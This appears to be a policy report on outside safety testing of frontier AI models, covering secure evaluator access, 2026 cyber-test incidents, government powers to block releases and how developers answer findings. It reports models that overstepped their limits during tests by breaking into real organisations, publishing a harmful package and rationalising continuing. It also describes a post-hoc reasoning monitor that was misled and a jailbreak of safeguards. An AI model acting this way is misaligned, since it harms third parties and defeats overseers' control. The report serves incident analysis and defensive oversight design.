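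The 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor may also affect whom the developers choose. Six of them need one at about the same time, and the specialist groups are small and busy. A large consultancy can supply staff quickly but is more likely to sell the developer other services or resell its products. A developer could hire a consultancy to check its procedures and keep the specialists for tests that require their expertise.

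A public register would make such ties easier to see. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report them for misconduct. Enrolment wouldn't prove that an auditor is competent, but a record of upheld complaints would give it reason to worry about its reputation as well as about losing a client. If auditors also had to list their other contracts with the developers they assess, a reader of Accenture's reports on Claude could learn from the register that Accenture sells Claude.

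## Protecting the model while outsiders test it

METR's team at Anthropic works on company computers, which makes it easier for Anthropic to control what leaves the company. Evaluators more often connect from their own offices, sometimes to a model with its safeguards turned off. Deeper access helps them find more, but each kind of access adds another way for the model, the methods behind it or its dangerous abilities to reach people who shouldn't have them.

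Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, trace the risks to attackers, honest mistakes and models that misbehave on their own. Their Google-supported report, published in May, draws on discussions with 39 experts and concentrates on attackers and mistakes. Within three months of its publication, the most prominent security failures in outside testing were cases where the model being tested had broken into someone else's computers.

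### A connection or a copy

A developer can send an evaluator a copy of the model or let the evaluator use it remotely. A copy is hard to take back. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

When evaluators connect to the model remotely, the parameters stay on the developer's servers and the developer can cut off a user at once. Charnock and colleagues explain that a suitable interface lets evaluators use some tools for examining the model's internal workings without giving them the parameters. Providing a copy of the model makes sense mainly when a government needs to test it on a computer with no outside connection, and the developer then has to rely on the government's security.

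*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that hackers, including those working for states, could steal or alter a model during a remote evaluation. The evaluator's login may be easier to steal than the model. Hurel and her co-authors describe how, in August 2025, hackers stole the digital keys of Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records, and used them to copy large amounts of data. An evaluator's login may give access to a model without safeguards, so it should work only from named machines and expire on the day testing ends.

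Someone who can only send prompts may still be able to copy some of a model's abilities by collecting many answers and training another model on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Evaluators also need many answers, so a low limit on prompts would keep them from testing the model properly. The developer can instead compare the evaluators' use of the model with the agreed test plan and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

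### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators usually need the safeguards turned off to measure what a model can do, and turned on to test the safeguards themselves. The developer can also remove only some of them, as in Anthropic's cyber tests, where the models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions but kept their safety training. A "helpful-only" version also lacks that training, which would make it especially useful to a criminal.

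Each evaluator should get the most protected version of the model that still allows their test. For example, a biology specialist rarely needs the cyber filters turned off, and if they stay on, anyone who steals the specialist's login gets a less dangerous model.

Safeguards also protect outsiders from the model during a test. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins it reported in July 2026.

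### The network that should have been closed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

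All six runs used test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers. The models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet connection was open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a fifth run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realized the company was real.

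Both companies made mistakes. Irregular's environment had an unnoticed open connection, and Irregular had chosen a company name that matched a real web address. Anthropic ran the models without filters, and its prompt set no limits on where they could look. Neither company checked every connection beforehand or watched the logs closely enough. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding between the companies, and Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

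Time pressure may have contributed. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically runs thousands of simulations or more in 48 to 72 hours. A developer that wants results that quickly is partly responsible for any checks its tester skips.

OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had attacked real companies during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Developers benefit from hiring an experienced specialist, but when several hire the same one, a mistake by that specialist can affect them all.

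Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By 9 September it was more critical of the models, and it now believes they interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to notice that a test isn't sealed off from the real internet and stop.

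### How the victims found out

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified the three incidents on Friday. On Monday it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it could reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic told the public on 30 July, while it was still trying to reach the third.

That was fairly quick once Anthropic knew, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. An organisation that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its stolen passwords, so even a weekend's delay matters. The developer or the tester should call those affected as soon as it has good evidence, without waiting to finish the investigation.

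The Record criticised Irregular for not saying whether anyone had notified those affected. Irregular did write in its post that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but it didn't give dates or explain who contacted them. When two companies are involved, each can easily assume that the other has notified those affected.

### When the tester leaves the internet on

The UK's AISI also had an incident that week, involving an internet connection it had deliberately opened so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the unauthorised actions to 25–28 July. AISI noticed on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour, but AISI had not been monitoring the agents' actions in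 real time.

Errors in the set-up also led some agents to believe they could solve the task only by going outside its limits. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so even separate runs could affect each other through the internet. AISI notified GitHub, where much of this happened, before publishing its report. The two then worked together to contact the users the agents had approached.

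Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second tester disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

Irregular argues that some tests need the internet because real attackers use it. A model that looks harmless on a closed network might do much better with a search engine. But testers can often supply what the model needs without full internet access, for instance by putting approved tools and saved web pages on the closed network. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is building finer controls for its cyber tests.

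### Anthropic's conditions for restarting

Anthropic soon resumed its internal cyber tests but kept the external ones on hold for longer. It had restarted those by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause came shortly before the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, when outside findings would have been especially useful. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

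Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the following practices.

| Practice | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Close the network by default, and check it before every evaluation | Nobody knew that Irregular's connection was open |
| Have the model try to escape first, offline and under close supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about |
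| Confirm that the task is solvable in principle | Agents look elsewhere when a task seems impossible |
| State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" | The prompts claimed that there was no internet, which was false |
| Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes outside the limits | Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts afterwards |

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. This is reasonable, but it gives the developer a say in how the evaluator tests the model. An evaluator should be free to report that the developer refused a test on security grounds.

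Live monitoring is the most important of these practices because the failures were rare. If Anthropic had reviewed a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, it would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time.

Monitoring every run is also difficult because, as Irregular points out, a hacking test is full of activity that looks suspicious. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms in Anthropic's set, or 235 for each real break-in. Ending those runs early would do little harm, but somebody would still have to read the alerts.

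The monitor also shouldn't rely on the model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the test, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A simple alarm for any traffic leaving a closed network would be even harder to mislead.

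### Classified or open premises

CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments, where government testers can use details of real attacks and weaknesses that they couldn't send to a company. But the testers may be unable to share the results with the engineers who have to fix the model. Executive Order 14409 promises developers confidentiality but not a usable explanation of the results.

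The developer and the government can agree on the minimum information that will be shared outside the classified setting. If a safeguard fails, this could be which safeguard failed, how serious the failure is, and whether a repaired version passes the same test. The government could also write an unclassified test that exposes the same weakness. It would help if a few of the developer's employees had security clearances, but they may not be allowed to tell colleagues why a change is necessary.

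Secrecy also makes it harder for the two teams to work together. Anthropic concluded from its work with American and British government testers that such partnerships are most effective when technical teams collaborate closely. Ordinary offices or a supervised room at the developer are better for this, and most tests don't need classified information.

### Keeping and deleting records

Test records can contain dangerous instructions, trade secrets and the evaluator's private test questions, so both sides have good reason to delete them. But Anthropic found the January incident in August only because it had kept the transcripts. If it had deleted them after 90 days, the affected organisation might never have learned of the break-in.

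A sensible compromise is for the evaluator to delete its working files soon after finishing its report, while one complete, encrypted set is kept for at least a year. If the developer holds that set, the evaluator needs a guaranteed right to consult it in case the developer later disputes a finding. The agreement should also bar the developer from training its models on the test questions, because doing so would inflate the next result. After an incident, all deletion should stop.

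Anyone who turns off a safeguard should also check that the logs still work. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges. The contractors were not evaluators, but the same mistake could happen in a safety test.

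Reading the records can be a huge job. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no others as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties to report an incident begin when a company knows about it, and that finding out can be very expensive. A developer that keeps poor records may therefore have fewer incidents to report.

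### Vetting people and organisations

About 50,000 contractors had access through Anthropic's unfiltered platforms. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even a fairly ordinary attacker. A developer that leaves vetting to vendors should at least find out what they check.

Evaluation teams are much smaller, so careful vetting is practical. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening personnel, using temporary accounts and giving each person only the access their role requires. They also warn that someone who evaluates several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

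A nonprofit with a dozen staff may not have a security team, but the developer has a large one. The developer could lend the nonprofit secure computers or pay for a security review instead of turning it away. Large institutions also make mistakes, as AISI's incident showed, so a developer should judge each test set-up as well as the organisation.

Vetting can also become a way to exclude critics. The developer should set the criteria before it knows who will apply, and it should give reasons for any rejection. A conviction for selling trade secrets is a good reason to refuse someone, but having written a harsh report about the developer's last model isn't.

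### Confidentiality that protects the developer

A confidentiality clause that keeps attack methods from criminals can also hide a developer's embarrassing failures.

Anthropic initially limited how its trusted partners could share what they learned through Mythos. In May 2026, lawmakers worried that such limits could weaken defences elsewhere, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Dario Amodei, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* (2026). Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, reports that Anthropic has loosened its terms, and partners may now inform other companies, regulators, software maintainers, journalists and the public if they follow the usual rules for disclosing security flaws responsibly.

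Testers that depend on developers for business may also disclose less than they know. Irregular waited for its customers to comment before it published its account, and it never gave a total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outside reader couldn't check anything in Irregular's account. AISI, which doesn't sell its services to developers, gave the number of runs and actions and named the models.

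One way around this is to let an independent investigator read the confidential records. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend, and access to transcripts. It has also allowed employees to share confidential information with METR. METR appears not to have published its findings by early December.

### What to agree before access begins

The developer and the evaluator should settle these points in writing before anyone gets a login:

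- **Access:** who may use which snapshot, from which machines, with which safeguards off, and when their accounts expire.
- **Network:** whether the internet is on, and who checks this before each evaluation.
- **Stopping a test:** who watches the runs live. Either side can end a run without asking the other.
- **Records:** who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may read them.
- **Staff:** the vetting criteria, and how someone can challenge a refusal.
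- **Classified results:** the minimum that the developer will learn, and by when.
- **Incidents:** who calls the people affected, within 24 hours. If that side fails to call, the other may do so without permission.
- **Other testers:** the developer warns everyone else who is testing its models within a day of discovering a failure that could affect them.
- **Disclosure:** either side may publish the fact that an incident happened, its date and the number of organisations affected, once those organisations know.

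## Government powers that can override the developer

An agreement between a developer and an evaluator about who may stop a test doesn't bind a government that wants to stop a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a single letter that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. The department used export law that nobody had previously applied to people chatting with an AI model.

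### What each side knew before the order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to Project Glasswing partners. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic warned at launch that somebody probably would eventually.

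Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises David Sacks's account, in which officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a minor jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, since a company shown weak evidence might well refuse to withdraw its main product.

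The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model, and it did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic's first statement described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon".

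Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back, but an outsider with Amazon's report could check the results. Officials may still have worried that a technique that unlocked a minor ability would later unlock a serious one.

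The government's own testers don't seem to have shared the alarm. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has published nothing that would show which account is right.

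### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public comment. Kessler said that, unlike a licence application, it doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that they didn't review this one. Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

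Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the Commerce Department cited. One covers military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Both depend on whether using a hosted model counts as exporting it. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer the model's parameters would probably qualify. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the parameters, and the bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

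Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through its answers, as Anthropic has often warned. But the export rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner the version of a program that runs on a computer is not a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

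Although the order's legal basis was doubtful and Anthropic disagreed with it, the company obeyed within hours because breaking export law can be a crime and a court challenge takes weeks or months. A government can therefore control a release in practice by using a power that a court might later reject.

### How the order ended

Commerce let a list of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after a suspension of nearly three weeks.

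By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left customers with a somewhat less useful model.

Besides the filter, Anthropic agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic also promised earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research, though it describes some of this as work already under way. Anthropic had not needed anyone's approval on 9 June, but Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with the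 company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most*).

### Why Executive Order 14409 didn't prevent this

The bar on licensing in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies only to the voluntary scheme for early access. The order does not affect agencies' other legal powers, so Commerce didn't breach it by imposing a licence requirement. Kessler later linked the voluntary scheme to his bureau's export powers. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's pathway. A developer deciding whether to join should consider that the bureau might use those powers if it declines.

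### Pressure through government contracts

The White House got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June just by asking. The Pentagon has pressured Anthropic by deciding what the military and its contractors may buy.

The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply chain risk and issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026. He relied on a 2018 procurement law meant to keep risky suppliers out of government systems, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Pentagon then began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in their defence work.

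Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under different laws, and the rulings conflict. In August, District Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials had acted illegally to make a public example of the company. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The majority thought it was enough that Claude's built-in restrictions could stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions is not the kind of risk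 the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

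The designation doesn't stop Anthropic from releasing anything, and other federal agencies can still buy Claude. But it penalises one part of a release decision, the choice of what the model will refuse to do. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get it blacklisted. They may exaggerate, since the dispute was about two military uses, not filters for bioweapons. Still, a developer that asks the Pentagon's advice on a restriction and then rejects it now has reason to worry about its government contracts.

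### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026. They come from the EU AI Act, a law written for AI, and follow a set order, unlike the powers used against Anthropic.

The Commission starts by asking the developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its ordinary interface, or access to the source code. A formal warning from the Act's scientific panel is one reason to begin an evaluation.

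If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the EU market. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can close the case by making the developer's promises binding.

A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. The developer has the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

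A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to launch, so these powers matter mostly after release. They also apply only in the EU. A developer told to withdraw a model there could keep selling it in the United States, whereas the June letter to a company in San Francisco led to two models being disabled worldwide. The European procedure gives a developer far more chance to defend itself, but it would be slow if a model were already helping someone attack a power grid.

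### Proposals in Congress

In October 2026, Anthropic was offering US lawmakers a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend an AI model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

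The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above the thresholds | Anthropic has shown it to lawmakers |
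| AI Kill Switch Act | US officials | A threat to human life or the economy | House members proposed it in July |
| Senate draft | The government, with a right to challenge it in court | The model is unsafe | Talks stalled in September |

A fourth proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has been before the House since the summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than that bill.

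For a while, the Senate talks seemed the most promising. On 10 September, senators from both parties hoped to introduce a bill within a week or so (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Their draft would also have given developers a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September, it was unclear whether they could introduce anything before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and Congress then left for its break.

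The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every Democrat supported a bill, they would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so those Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. But Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

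Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees signs that kill switches might attract enough votes to survive a veto. He thinks stronger rules would probably pass only after another shocking incident. Anthropic opposes mandatory kill switches for whole models and would rather disable a single agent or a single customer's access. It made that argument to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in an October letter that also asked for court orders against models posing a "serious risk", CNA reports. California could therefore act before Congress.

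### For and against a court-supervised power to block

The developer is poorly placed to make the final decision about a very dangerous model, because other people would bear most of the harm. If someone else must be able to stop it, a judge has clear advantages over a cabinet secretary who can act by letter. If a judge's approval had been required in June, Commerce would have had to present the Amazon report in court. Anthropic could have answered that at least eight other models had written the same exploit, and the request would almost certainly have failed the draft bill's thresholds. A judge would also ask why the government was acting against one company and not its competitors. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

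Critics of a narrow power can fairly say that its thresholds would let dangerous models through. Suppose evaluators conclude that a release carries a 2% chance of a cyberattack costing $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a judge might well decide that a 2% risk isn't "imminent". Evidence gathered before launch will usually support only an estimate like this, because no attack has happened yet. A law could address this by setting a lower probability threshold for larger harms.

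Judges also know little about AI and would rely heavily on evaluators whom the developers pay. The 72-hour rule could make developers more guarded with those evaluators, since anything the evaluators see might end up in court.

People who distrust government power worry that officials will stretch whatever authority they have, as they did with export law. That is a good argument against a broad power such as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but it is less persuasive against a narrow one because the government can already force models off the market with less evidence and no judge.

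A new law would improve on this only if it replaced the improvised methods. Anthropic's draft would reportedly bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, but Commerce sent the June letter. Unless the bill also stopped the department from using export controls in this way, officials could still send another letter, which would be easier than persuading a judge. The draft as reported also would not stop the Pentagon from punishing a developer through its contracts.

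### Whether early consultation makes an override less likely

Anthropic consulted the US government for weeks before launching Fable 5, and the government overrode it three days after the launch. OpenAI told officials about GPT-5.6 in advance and ended up with a list of approved customers. These two cases alone do not show that consulting the government invites interference.

The cases can't show whether consultation itself affects how much officials worry about a model. Developers consult most about their strongest models, which are also the ones that worry officials most, so consultation and concern would occur together even if one had no effect on the other. Testing for an effect would require a case in which an American developer launched a comparable model without telling the government, and there is none here. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have mattered more than anything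 the company did before the launch.

Consulting officials could plausibly raise the chance of some interference while lowering the chance of the worst kind. Suppose a developer that tells officials nothing has a 10% chance of a forced withdrawal. Consulting them lowers that to 5% but adds a 20% chance that they will ask for a 10-day delay. At the earlier figure of $20 million a day, the expected cost of the delay is $40 million, so consulting pays for itself only if a withdrawal would cost more than $800 million. Nineteen days of lost sales would cost $380 million. The remaining $420 million would have to come from losing customers who no longer trust the product to stay available, which is quite possible for a model that hospitals or banks depend on.

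The European Commission can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, so a developer that supplies good evidence early removes one of the grounds for an investigation.

A developer can also prepare for an override it can't prevent. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use and how easy it is to find. If the company and the government had agreed on such a scale before June, they could have argued about the jailbreak's score instead of whether Fable had become a weapon. The developer should also arrange for partners like Amazon to send it any serious finding when they tell the government.

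A developer's cheapest preparation for an order like Commerce's may be to learn who its customers are. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off every American user too because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. A developer that had already verified the nationality of staff at its largest US customers could have kept serving those it knew were not restricted. Checking everyone would be intrusive and expensive, but hospitals and utilities might accept it to avoid losing access to the model.

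## Answering the advice and showing what it changed

Advice can affect a release only if it reaches someone who can change the plan while there is still time. Before testing starts, a developer should settle who will read the findings, who will answer them and who will make the final decision. It should also keep a dated record of the findings, the answers and the decision. Without that record, neither its board nor outsiders can tell later whether the consultation made a difference.

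### Who receives the advice

It makes sense to send third parties' advice to the launch team, since its engineers can reproduce and repair flaws. But the team also has the most to lose from a delay, and each manager who summarises a warning may soften it. If three people in a row each have a 90% chance of passing a warning on without softening it, it reaches top management intact only 73% of the time (0.9³).

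A better arrangement is for the adviser to send the same document on the same day to three people: an engineer who will try to reproduce the finding, a safety lead who will answer it, and a member of the oversight body. The adviser should also be able to contact that member later without going through management. No developer should rely on overseers finding things out by chance, as an OpenAI director reportedly did with Microsoft's test in India.

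At OpenAI, outside opinions go first to the Safety Advisory Group, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a team of internal safety leaders from across the company. Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the group reads a report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The safeguards report covers the ways severe harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains and any gaps in the evidence. The group may also ask for independent expert opinions, which become part of the analysis.

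The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Company leaders then decide. The group tries to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible for a small flaw that a filter can fix. Given that aim, an evaluator who thinks a delay is necessary should explain why nothing milder would work.

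OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. An engineer who worked with an evaluator could see from that summary whether a serious finding had been dropped before the results reached leadership.

These arrangements may be changing. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. An evaluator starting work with OpenAI should ask who now does these jobs.

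### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

In an update for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release. That is the most useful power an oversight body can have over a launch, because it works within days and doesn't require firing the chief executive.

There is less evidence of how the committee uses it. In September 2024, four days after launching the first version of its o1 model, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the full board had reviewed the model's safety assessment and would keep receiving reports on later models, including after release. The statement does not specify whether the directors finished their review before the launch.

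OpenAI's more recent governance framework, published on 28 May 2026, makes the committee responsible for overseeing material changes to the framework. For more detail on deployment decisions, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in August. An adviser who is counting on the committee's power to delay a release should get OpenAI to confirm that the rewrite keeps that power. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, so a finding about a European launch may need to reach two boards.

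Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the company's founding documents let them choose a majority of the board. This gives them influence over who runs the company, but choosing directors is a slow way to affect a launch planned for next week.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, gave the trust a more direct but weaker role in releases. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the supporting report and any outside feedback with the board and the trust. The trustees could object, but the policy did not require their consent. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so the current rules on who must see a decision may differ.

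On paper, then, OpenAI has the stronger check on a single release. But directors at both companies depend on the support of people who want the company to grow. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's directors have had to consider public shareholders since the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Directors who would struggle to remove a chief executive may still be able to delay a release by two weeks, which is a good reason to give them that power explicitly.

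### How to answer a finding

A developer should answer each finding and each recommendation separately. For example, it may agree that a safeguard fails but reject a recommended four-week delay because it has a quicker fix. If it replies only that it "welcomes the evaluator's input", readers can't tell which findings and recommendations it accepted.

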